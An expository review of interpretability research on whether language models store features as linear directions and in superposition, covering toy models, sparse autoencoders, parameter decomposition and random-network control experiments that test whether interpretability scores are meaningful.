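There is strong evidence that models represent many individual features as linear directions. Lee and colleagues list studies of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Claude 3 Sonnet that found directions for features such as sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, political views, dates and places. Several of these studies also changed the model's behaviour by altering its activations along these directions. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write about the bridge. A shared preference for linear tools can't explain these effects, though it may explain why few groups reported curves. If the directions had been artefacts of the probes, most of these interventions should not have produced effects that matched the features.

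Steering can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. Braun tested one steering method on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and found it reliable for only some behaviours. It worked better where the differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and where the two kinds of example lay further apart along the steering direction. Braun suspects that a straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. Seven styles of prompt also produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with each behaviour having one true direction.

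Lewis Smith distinguished the strong and weak forms in 2024, and thought the weak form already had considerable evidence behind it. Smith objects to inferring, from the existence of many linear features, that a long enough catalogue of them would describe everything a model does. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A large catalogue might list all nine coloured shapes but miss the six parts the model builds them from, so a longer catalogue could mean less understanding. Similarly, finding a feature for Arabic text does not explain how the model recognises Arabic.

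Smith also argues that a model can know something without having a feature for it. A chess program may well represent the board, but it still has to choose a move from that representation. If every such step needed a further representation, the explanation would never end. At some point the program must move its knights correctly through many small dispositions, without a direction that represents the rule. A defender of the strong form could reply that the missing features exist but don't match any human concept. That reply is hard to test and makes it less clear what evidence would count against the strong form.

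Counting successful studies does little to settle this dispute. If 70% of the features in language models were linear, a study of one randomly chosen feature would find a direction 70% of the time, compared with 100% if the strong form were true. Each success would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of the strong form. Ten successes would give a combined ratio of about 35 if researchers chose features at random. But researchers tend to choose features for which they expect to find a direction, and failures are harder to publish, so each ratio is closer to 1. The concentric code in recurrent networks is a genuine counterexample to the strong form, and a single counterexample outweighs any number of successes.

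The agreement therefore supports the weak form of the claim well: for some features, in particular models and layers and on particular data, researchers can use a direction to read the feature and often to change it. It gives moderate support to the broader claim that directions approximate many features well over the range that models normally use. It can't show that networks themselves store information as directions, because a gently curved representation would give almost the same results in most of the probing and steering experiments so far.

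## Superposition: agreement among theories, toy models and trained networks

If features are directions, a layer can hold only as many perpendicular features as it has dimensions, usually a few thousand. A language model seems to need far more, since it can write about many more people, places and subjects than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features by letting their directions overlap. It assumes that these features are directions, so it can't be more certain than that assumption.

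Versions of the superposition idea appear in neuroscience, signal processing, research on word meanings and AI safety, but much of this apparent agreement comes from one piece of mathematics that later fields took from earlier ones. That mathematics describes what a network could do, not what trained networks actually do.

### Why overlapping directions can work

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the basic model as

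h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where f lists the values of d features, w_i is the direction for feature i, and h is the vector of m activations, with m smaller than d. If every direction has length 1, reading feature i along its own direction gives

w_i·h = f_i + the sum of f_j(w_i·w_j) over all other features j.

The sum is interference, the amount that other features add to the reading. It can't be zero for every feature at once, because with d features in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three features in two dimensions, this minimum is 1.5. Three directions at equal angles around a circle reach it exactly, since each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

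Sparsity makes interference tolerable because absent features add nothing to it. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If k features are present with a value of 1 each, the interference on a reading is therefore typically about √(k/m). In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 10 present features give interference of about 0.1, which is small beside a true reading of 1, but 250 give about 0.5, which makes the readings unreliable. These typical values are the same whether the layer stores two thousand features or two million.

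How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the reader. Suppose a single neuron has to store two features, each of which is present (1) with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). The network can store them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A reader can then recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the reader finds neither. This happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of the variance that the reader explains is

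R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

That is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. With p at 0.01, it gives 0.51 instead of 1 when only the first feature is present, and −0.49 instead of 0 when only the second is. It explains exactly half the variance no matter how rare the features are, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

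Sharing the neuron still gives a lower expected squared error than storing only one feature, provided p is below ½. If the neuron stores only the first feature and the reader always guesses that the second is absent, the expected squared error is p. If the two features share the neuron, both readings are wrong when both features are present, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error fiftyfold.

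Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be for one linear reader to recover every combination of up to k present features out of d, within a fixed error. A width of order k² log d is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. The first width is enough because random directions in a space that wide overlap by less than ε/k, so k present features can shift a reading by at most ε.

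Sparse optimisation needs less width than a linear reader. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce h, and can recover them from a width of order k log(d/k). When ten times as many features are present, it needs about ten times the width, while a linear reader needs roughly a hundred times. However, sparse optimisation usually takes many steps, whereas the next layer of a network can use a linear reading at once.

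Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and an operation such as ReLU to a linear reader doesn't raise its limit by much. This is consistent with the two-feature example because their bound covers every allowed combination, including the one in which both features are present and cancel. R² is an average, so combinations that almost never occur hardly affect it.

The number of features can grow exponentially with the layer's width for either kind of reader. These theorems show that a layer has room for so many features, but they would hold even if no trained network used superposition.

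### Separate discoveries and borrowed mathematics

The idea that a concept can be spread over many units, with each unit taking part in many concepts, is older than the theorems. Barez and colleagues trace it to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn such distributed codes. Superposition also requires a network to represent more concepts than it has units, which a distributed code doesn't have to do.

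The equation h = Wf came from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build any patch of a natural photograph. The patterns they found resembled the edges and bars to which cells in the visual cortex respond. This approach became known as sparse coding. In the 2000s Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others developed compressed sensing, which used the same equation to work out how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a sparse signal, for example in medical scanning.

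A word such as "tie" has several meanings, including a piece of clothing and a drawn match, but a word embedding gives it a single vector. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how people write, that this vector is approximately the sum of one vector per meaning, each weighted by how often the word has that meaning. They then used sparse coding to recover the separate meanings from the embeddings. This comes closest to an early discovery of superposition in a trained model, because nobody had designed the embeddings to work that way. But the result concerns a stored list of word vectors, not the activations of a running network.

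Neuroscientists have also found neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of things. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex and explained that mixing might be useful because it spreads a few task variables over more dimensions of brain activity, so that a linear readout can distinguish more combinations. Superposition does nearly the reverse, fitting many features into few dimensions. Researchers in both fields agree that single neurons often respond to several things, but they explain it differently, and only superposition requires more features than dimensions.

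There are therefore fewer independent discoveries than fields. Brain recordings and studies of artificial networks separately found neurons with mixed responses. Sparse coding and compressed sensing began with different aims, though they share an equation. Arora and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, and the designers of sparse autoencoders all built on that mathematics. A theorem does not need to be rediscovered to be true, but its use in five fields gives no more reason than its use in one to think that a language model's activations meet its conditions.

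### What the toy models share

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training would produce superposition. They trained very small networks to pass a list of invented feature values, f, through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The output was ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where W stores the features along directions in the narrow layer, Wᵀ reads along the same directions, and b is a learned offset. Training reduced the squared difference between this output and f.

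When features were usually present, the networks gave a dimension to each of the most important ones and dropped the rest. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare, and the directions representing those features often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

Later toy models suggest what Weisberg calls a robust theorem, a conditional result that several models share because they have a common core. Here the core is a setup in which researchers supply the features, few features are present at once, and the network is trained to reconstruct them after encoding them linearly in fewer dimensions. Under these conditions, other things being equal, the network learns overlapping directions from which a suitable decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

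Researchers have varied much of the setup around this core result. In 2022, Adam Scherlis and colleagues used a quadratic model that they could analyse exactly. In it, when features are independent and average zero, some share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average of a feature's value to the fourth power, divided by the square of its average squared value. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing becomes worthwhile when p falls below a third. Features still overlapped in this model, but their directions tended to form one large block instead of the small polygons seen in the earlier model.

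Another variation required networks to remember features over time. Shi and colleagues report that the best networks with two dimensions could hold five features if they had to repeat them immediately, three after a delay of one step, and one after a delay of three steps or more.

The evidence for computing with overlapping features has proved less robust than the evidence for storing them. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had slightly mixed the features in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

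Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network without the mixing and varied the penalty for errors. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and handled all the features about equally well. So a network can compute in superposition, but whether it learns to do so may depend on the error penalty, which makes no such difference to storage. The three papers share a senior author, so the correction came from people close to the original work, and outsiders have tested the toy models of computation less than the number of papers might suggest.

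### Correlated features

Most of these models used features that occurred independently, whereas in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar toy network on features that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. In this network interference often helped. For example, the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which usually brought it closer to the correct value.

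The directions for related words also clustered together instead of spreading as far apart as possible, and those for the twelve months formed a circle. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and clear again when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours clustering because keeping d separate directions of length 1 requires a total squared length of about d, while projecting correlated features onto m shared dimensions requires only m.

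The result supports the robust theorem's claim that directions overlap, but removes its claim that interference is just noise that the network must filter out. This brings the toy models closer to language models, in which researchers had already found clusters and circles that earlier toy models didn't explain. It also makes circles harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues treated the circle of months in language models as one two-dimensional feature, but in the toy network a circle arose from twelve features that each had a single direction.

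Correlation also makes feature counts harder to interpret. If two features always occur together, one neuron can store both, and a linear readout can recover each of them perfectly. By the usual definition, the network represents two features in one dimension, although it has stored only one piece of information. Real correlations are weaker, but the more closely features depend on one another, the less remarkable it is that they outnumber the dimensions.

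All the toy models, including this one, have more features than dimensions because their designers built them that way. We can use them to learn what a network would do under that constraint, but we would have to study language models themselves to find out whether they face it.

### Sparse autoencoders in trained networks

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for direct signs of superposition in Pythia, a family of open language models. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other sequences. This would be expected if features overlapped, but the compound might also have been a combination of finer features, each with its own neuron. The researchers did not try to show that there were more features than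 neurons.

Later that year, two groups published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to Pythia models, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to a one-layer transformer. Both found that the learned dictionary entries were easier to interpret than neurons. Because the teams and models were different, this agreement is good evidence that the result didn't come from one team's mistake. But both groups started from the superposition hypothesis and used the same method, taken from sparse coding, so the second paper is more like a replication of the first than a case of convergence. Cunningham also co-wrote Anthropic's follow-up the next year, so the groups did not stay separate.

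That follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), presents superposition as a reason for using sparse autoencoders, not as a finding. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the entries were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words), leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live entries. This number grew with dictionary size, so none of these figures measures how many features the model has. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token. This fits the assumption of sparsity, but it is partly a result of training, which penalises activity.

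The success of sparse autoencoders is also weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because a dictionary can contain interpretable entries even when the network has no more features than dimensions. Some dictionaries score well even with very little learning. Suppose researchers find interpretable entries 90% of the time if a model uses superposition and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1.5, however many groups confirm that the entries are interpretable. Someone who gave superposition a probability of 0.5 should therefore raise it to 0.6 at most.

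Comparisons between networks offer a somewhat better test. If two networks store the same features in different overlapping directions, comparing their raw activations should make the networks look less alike than they are. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. Two networks with 1,000 neurons each, holding the same 10,000 features in unrelated random directions, would score only about 0.09 on a standard similarity measure on which identical networks score 1.

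In pretrained image and language models, sparse-autoencoder entries matched better across networks than raw activations did, as this account predicts. The paper fairly calls this "consistent with superposition", but the match would also improve if the autoencoders discarded details on which the networks happened to differ.

### The argument from scaling laws

Evidence that doesn't depend on dictionaries comes from scaling laws, which describe the regular way a language model's error falls as the model grows. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued that interference could explain part of this pattern. If a model stores far more features than it has dimensions and their directions spread out roughly evenly, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or width. The error from interference should then halve each time the width doubles. They fitted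 the error of open language models to an inverse power of the width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the 1 their theory predicts.

This numerical prediction could have been badly wrong, so it counts for more than another interpretable dictionary would. But it supports superposition inside language models only indirectly. As Shi and colleagues explain, the analysis treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examines overlap only at the output. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so overlap there is unavoidable. The prediction also requires that features not differ too much in frequency, because the exponent changes in toy models where they do. Superposition isn't the only possible source of an exponent near 1, either. In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues derived one for very wide networks from a general argument that doesn't involve features.

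Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared models with 152 combinations of depth and width, measuring how strongly each trained model's output responded to small changes in its input. Among models of equal size with at least 10 million parameters, those with lower error also responded less strongly, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. They connect this measure with superposition but acknowledge that it doesn't count features. They also prove that the same relationship can arise in ordinary linear regression when a model fits noise, so it is weak evidence that large models store overlapping features.

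### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition approaches the question through a network's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces, each reading along one direction and writing along another. They also trained a separate network to predict which pieces mattered for each token.

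The researchers trained this network to mark as few pieces as possible as important. The model's output still had to stay nearly the same when they removed any combination of the unimportant pieces, fully or partly. They tried random combinations and also searched for the most damaging ones.

The method produces a more stable count than dictionaries do. Shi and colleagues describe runs with between half and four times the 38,912 pieces available in the main decomposition. The number of live pieces stayed near 6,500–7,000 throughout. The comparison included transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Their number of live entries grew with dictionary size.

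Bushnaq and colleagues think the rule about removing any combination explains the difference. Given more room, a transcoder can replace one entry for animals with separate entries for dogs and cats. Parameter decomposition discourages this split because a piece for dogs must not distort the output if it stays switched on in a text about cats. It would do so if it still carried out the general computation for animals.

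A count that stays the same when researchers enlarge their tool is more likely to reflect the model. But things other than the tool's capacity could also affect the count, and the main decomposition ended with 9,972 live pieces, well above 7,000.

Even a perfectly stable count would not establish superposition. The model has 24 of these weight tables, and standard algebra can split each into at most 768 pieces with perpendicular directions, or 18,432 in total. That is nearly twice the number of live pieces, so the total alone doesn't require any overlap. Some tables might still have more than 768 live pieces, and pieces from different tables may overlap in the 768 dimensions that the layers share. To use the count as evidence of superposition, researchers would have to show which pieces handle different features.

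The decomposition is also imperfect, because pieces marked as unimportant could together ruin the model's output. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, they differed by 40. The method is different, but the research isn't entirely separate, since Lee Sharkey co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the designers allowed for more pieces than dimensions because they expected superposition. Parameter decomposition can still catch errors that come from studying activations alone, but so far only one small language model has been decomposed this way.

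### Other reasons for neurons to respond to several things

Polysemantic neurons were the original reason to suspect superposition, but they have other possible causes, including rotation. Two features can each affect the same two neurons and still lie at right angles, as sentiment and text length did in the earlier example. A linear reader can then recover both without interference. Rotation is especially plausible in the main stream of activations between layers, because nothing in the design of a transformer favours the neurons' axes there.

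Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. In 2024 Victor Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because training starts from random weights, two features may lean towards the same neuron by chance, and either noise or pressure towards sparse activity can then keep them there. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

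A list of what a neuron responds to can't distinguish these explanations from superposition. The angles between feature directions can rule out rotation, since rotation leaves those angles unchanged. But researchers first have to find the right directions, and related meanings can also cause overlap. They can distinguish crowding from accident by changing the network's width. Overlap due to crowding should disappear once the network is wide enough for each feature to have its own dimension, while some accidental sharing should remain.

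In 2026, Edward Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. In small classifiers with artificial data, the most effective attacks exploited overlap between the directions representing different classes. When the network's width equalled the number of classes, these directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. In larger image classifiers, attacks followed the pattern of overlap more closely as the researchers narrowed the network.

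This is good evidence that crowding caused the overlap in the small classifiers. The test worked because the researchers knew the classes in advance, and therefore how much width would be enough. Nobody can yet run the same test on the middle layers of a large language model, because nobody knows how many features they have.

### Why superposition is still a hypothesis

Barez and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, still call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". Their reasons are that polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, that dictionary methods can find interpretable features without it, and that Lecomte and colleagues have shown another way for polysemantic neurons to arise. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

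Despite this caution, one form of superposition is hardly in doubt. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and represents each one at its input with 768 numbers. The token vectors must therefore overlap, but the model can still tell the tokens apart. If "the current token is *bridge*" counts as a feature, the input holds 50,277 features in 768 dimensions. This is the easiest case, because only one of those features is present at a time, and the designers guaranteed the overlap when they chose the vocabulary and the width.

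The superposition hypothesis is interesting mainly for the middle layers, where many features may be present at once and there is no list of them to start from. Those layers have room for superposition, toy models learn to use such room, and language models need to distinguish many things. These points make superposition in the middle layers more likely than not, but they are plausibility arguments more than measurements. A direct test would have to find more features than dimensions in a single middle layer, all recoverable by one specified reader. The total also couldn't simply grow with the size of the tool, and the features couldn't be near-copies of one another.

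## Control experiments: do the methods report structure where there is none?

Interpretable dictionary entries are weak evidence for superposition if sparse autoencoders also produce them from networks without superposition. Researchers can check for such false positives with a null control, which means running the same method on a system known to lack the structure they are looking for. They usually choose a network with random weights, because it has learned nothing.

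As in the probability models above, agreement adds little confidence when methods give positive results almost regardless of the truth. If two methods find a sentiment direction in every network, including random ones, their agreement on a trained network should not raise confidence in the finding.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If it tests 10,000 volumes and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem active even in a dead brain. Researchers can prevent this by making each test stricter as the number of tests grows, but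 the salmon analysis did not include this correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older Google language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched every layer for activation patterns that correlated with whether a sentence was favourable. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty would by luck. A probe on the same activations also classified the sentences better than chance.

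Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, so the paper treats this as the easy case. In harder cases, the result is far above chance but no better than the same method's result on a random network. Correcting for chance will not remove such a result, because the random network does contain the information.

### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues took trained image networks and replaced their weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. Some kinds of map lost their structure, as they should have. Others, including one called guided backpropagation, still outlined the object after the layers that make the decision had become random. Those maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Two such methods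 could agree closely about a picture because both trace its edges.

Probes succeed on random networks for a different reason. Suppose a reader with weights v can recognise favourable sentences from the input vector x by computing v·x. A random layer turns x into h = Wx. If W can be inverted, a probe with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀv gets exactly the same readings from h, because

((W⁻¹)ᵀv)·(Wx) = v·x.

This calculation leaves out the non-linear steps in real layers, but random mixing often leaves "superb" and "awful" easy to tell apart. A probe can therefore recover sentiment from the random network, but this doesn't show that the network computed sentiment or uses it.

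Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied a small language model trained only on written lists of chess moves. They also took a version with random weights and probed it for castling rights, meaning whether a player may still make a special move with the king and rook. Shi and colleagues report that those probes scored 0.89 out of 1. Players tend to lose the right as a game goes on, so a probe can do well from the move number and the notation without any representation of the board.

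*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each trained network with a set of random ones instead of with chance. The probability that a trained network outscores all of 20 random versions by luck is 1/21, just under 5%. For probing, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

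In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. For Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and for the third they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. They also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of its word vectors. A word then had a different vector each time it appeared, so the autoencoders should find no interpretable entries.

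They trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. A language model wrote a description of each entry from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage had activated the entry. The random networks often scored close to the trained network, especially in the larger models, while the noise-fed version scored near chance. Measures of how well the dictionary rebuilt the activations showed a similar pattern.

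The entries from trained and randomised models differed more than their scores did. In randomised versions of the largest model, one entry responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Such entries are easy to describe, so they score well. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some entries combined high entropy with an accurate description. Entropy stayed low in the random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score can't establish that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, but they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

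The result also weakens the argument that a dictionary's success is evidence of superposition. If the input vectors are already sparse sums of features, x = Dz, a random layer turns them into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse values z. A dictionary might therefore succeed on a later layer because any passage of text contains only a few of the possible words, whatever the network has learned. In small simulations, random networks could even make data look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains their results.

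Some of the early evidence for dictionaries still stands. When Bricken and colleagues introduced theirs in 2023, they ran a version of this control on a one-layer transformer, and the description scores differed clearly between the trained network and a random one. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores from their smallest random models. But most claims of interest concern large models, where the gap between trained and random models was narrower.

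### Causal abstraction without limits

Tests that intervene on a network may have this problem too. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers first choose a map that links parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third to their sum. While the network is calculating 2 + 3 + 1, researchers replace the part linked to the first sum with the corresponding part from a run that began 4 + 4. If the network uses this algorithm, its output should change from 6 to 9.

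Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, this test is uninformative if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, because any network can then be mapped to any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that this result covers random networks too. Roughly, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself and then pick out whatever activations produce the required answer.

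Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps. Researchers usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, so these studies can't provide fully independent support for that hypothesis. The restriction also keeps the methods from finding curved structure. But dropping it could let them report structure that isn't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

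### Dictionaries with frozen directions

Another kind of control keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each entry is active, and a decoder, which holds the entries' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B. In some, they froze the decoder or the encoder at random values. In others, they let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. If the usual scores measure learned features, ordinary dictionaries should score far higher than these.

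The table gives results for one type of autoencoder in a middle layer. The probing test uses the single entry that best picks out a concept, such as a profession or a language. Chance is a score of 0.5. The editing test swaps entries between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
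|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the entries scored 0.90 for the ordinary dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained dictionaries, but they used the best control for each test, and no single control did well on every test. Across all the layers and models they tried, ordinary dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing test was uninformative at two of the three sites, where every dictionary scored about 0.5.

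The editing result for directions kept near their start is less damaging than it looks, because the limit leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can put 0.6 of its length into a new, perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training could raise the cosine between an entry and that feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with the feature, editing still scored 0.68. It fell to 0.55 when the decoder was completely frozen.

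The probing result is harder to dismiss. Probing depends on when an entry is active, so the frozen encoder is the strictest control for it. Even when random directions determined when entries were active, the best entry achieved over 60% of the ordinary dictionary's advantage over chance. Among tens of thousands of random entries, a few will by chance track almost any broad concept. An entry that tracks sentiment in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that training found a sentiment feature, and a similar report from a second large dictionary has the same weakness.

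### Tests with known answers

Controls of this kind show when a score is too easy to achieve. To test whether a dictionary recovers the right features, researchers need data whose features they already know. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct sparsity.

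BatchTopK, a widely used type of sparse autoencoder, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A direction counted as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Two other types did about as badly. The problem was hard because, with 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is about 0.45. But it was solvable, since a fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data.

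When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Several teams using these dictionaries could therefore agree about the common features and all miss the same rare ones. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because its frozen versions also came close to the trained one on Gemma.

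Researchers can use synthetic data, where the true features are known, to check a scoring method as well as a dictionary. In 2026 David Chanin built a dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions in a synthetic data set and gave it exactly the right values. Shi and colleagues report that 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above it on a standard test of how well a dictionary can remove a misleading correlation. Agreement between laboratories on that score would therefore be little evidence of which dictionary had found the features.

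Board games allow a more realistic test. Karvonen and colleagues studied a chess model trained on 16 million human games. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, so it very probably keeps track of the board, and they could list facts it should represent, such as a knight on f3. Their first measure, coverage, takes the entry that best detects each fact, scores it with a penalty for both false alarms and misses, and averages the scores across facts. The second, board reconstruction, takes the entries that were right at least 95% of the time in one set of games and uses them to rebuild positions in another.

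| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from hundreds of dictionaries for each game. The gap between trained and random networks is large, so a high reconstruction score is good evidence that the network has learned about the board. The gap between dictionaries and probes suggests that dictionaries miss much of what the network represents, though the probes had the advantage of labelled positions.

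Karvonen and colleagues needed a further control because dictionaries scored 0.52 on board reconstruction even in the chess model's first layer, where probes found little information about the board. Many pieces stay on their starting squares, and an entry can predict those without tracking the game. When the researchers left such pieces out, the score fell to 0.01.

The results for chess and language probably differ because of what the input already contains. A random network can pass on the word "small", and an entry for that word looks like a feature. In chess, no single move in the list gives the positions of all the pieces, so the network has to work them out. Random networks are a more demanding control for findings about what a network has to compute than for findings about what it could copy from the text.

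### After a method fails or passes

A method's failure on a null control doesn't refute the hypothesis the method was meant to test. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C is no evidence that the room is at some other temperature. If a score turns out to be uninformative, confidence in the hypothesis should return to what it was before the score was known. Language models may still represent features as overlapping directions even if description scores can't show that they do.

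A method that fails on one score may still be useful for other purposes. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, checking whether changing a few dictionary entries could have the same effect as pasting in activations from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones, so random directions were a poor substitute. The test is also closer to what researchers want from a feature, which is precise control over a known behaviour. The result supports dictionaries for one task in one small model, but it is weak evidence about the millions of unlabelled entries in a large model's dictionary.

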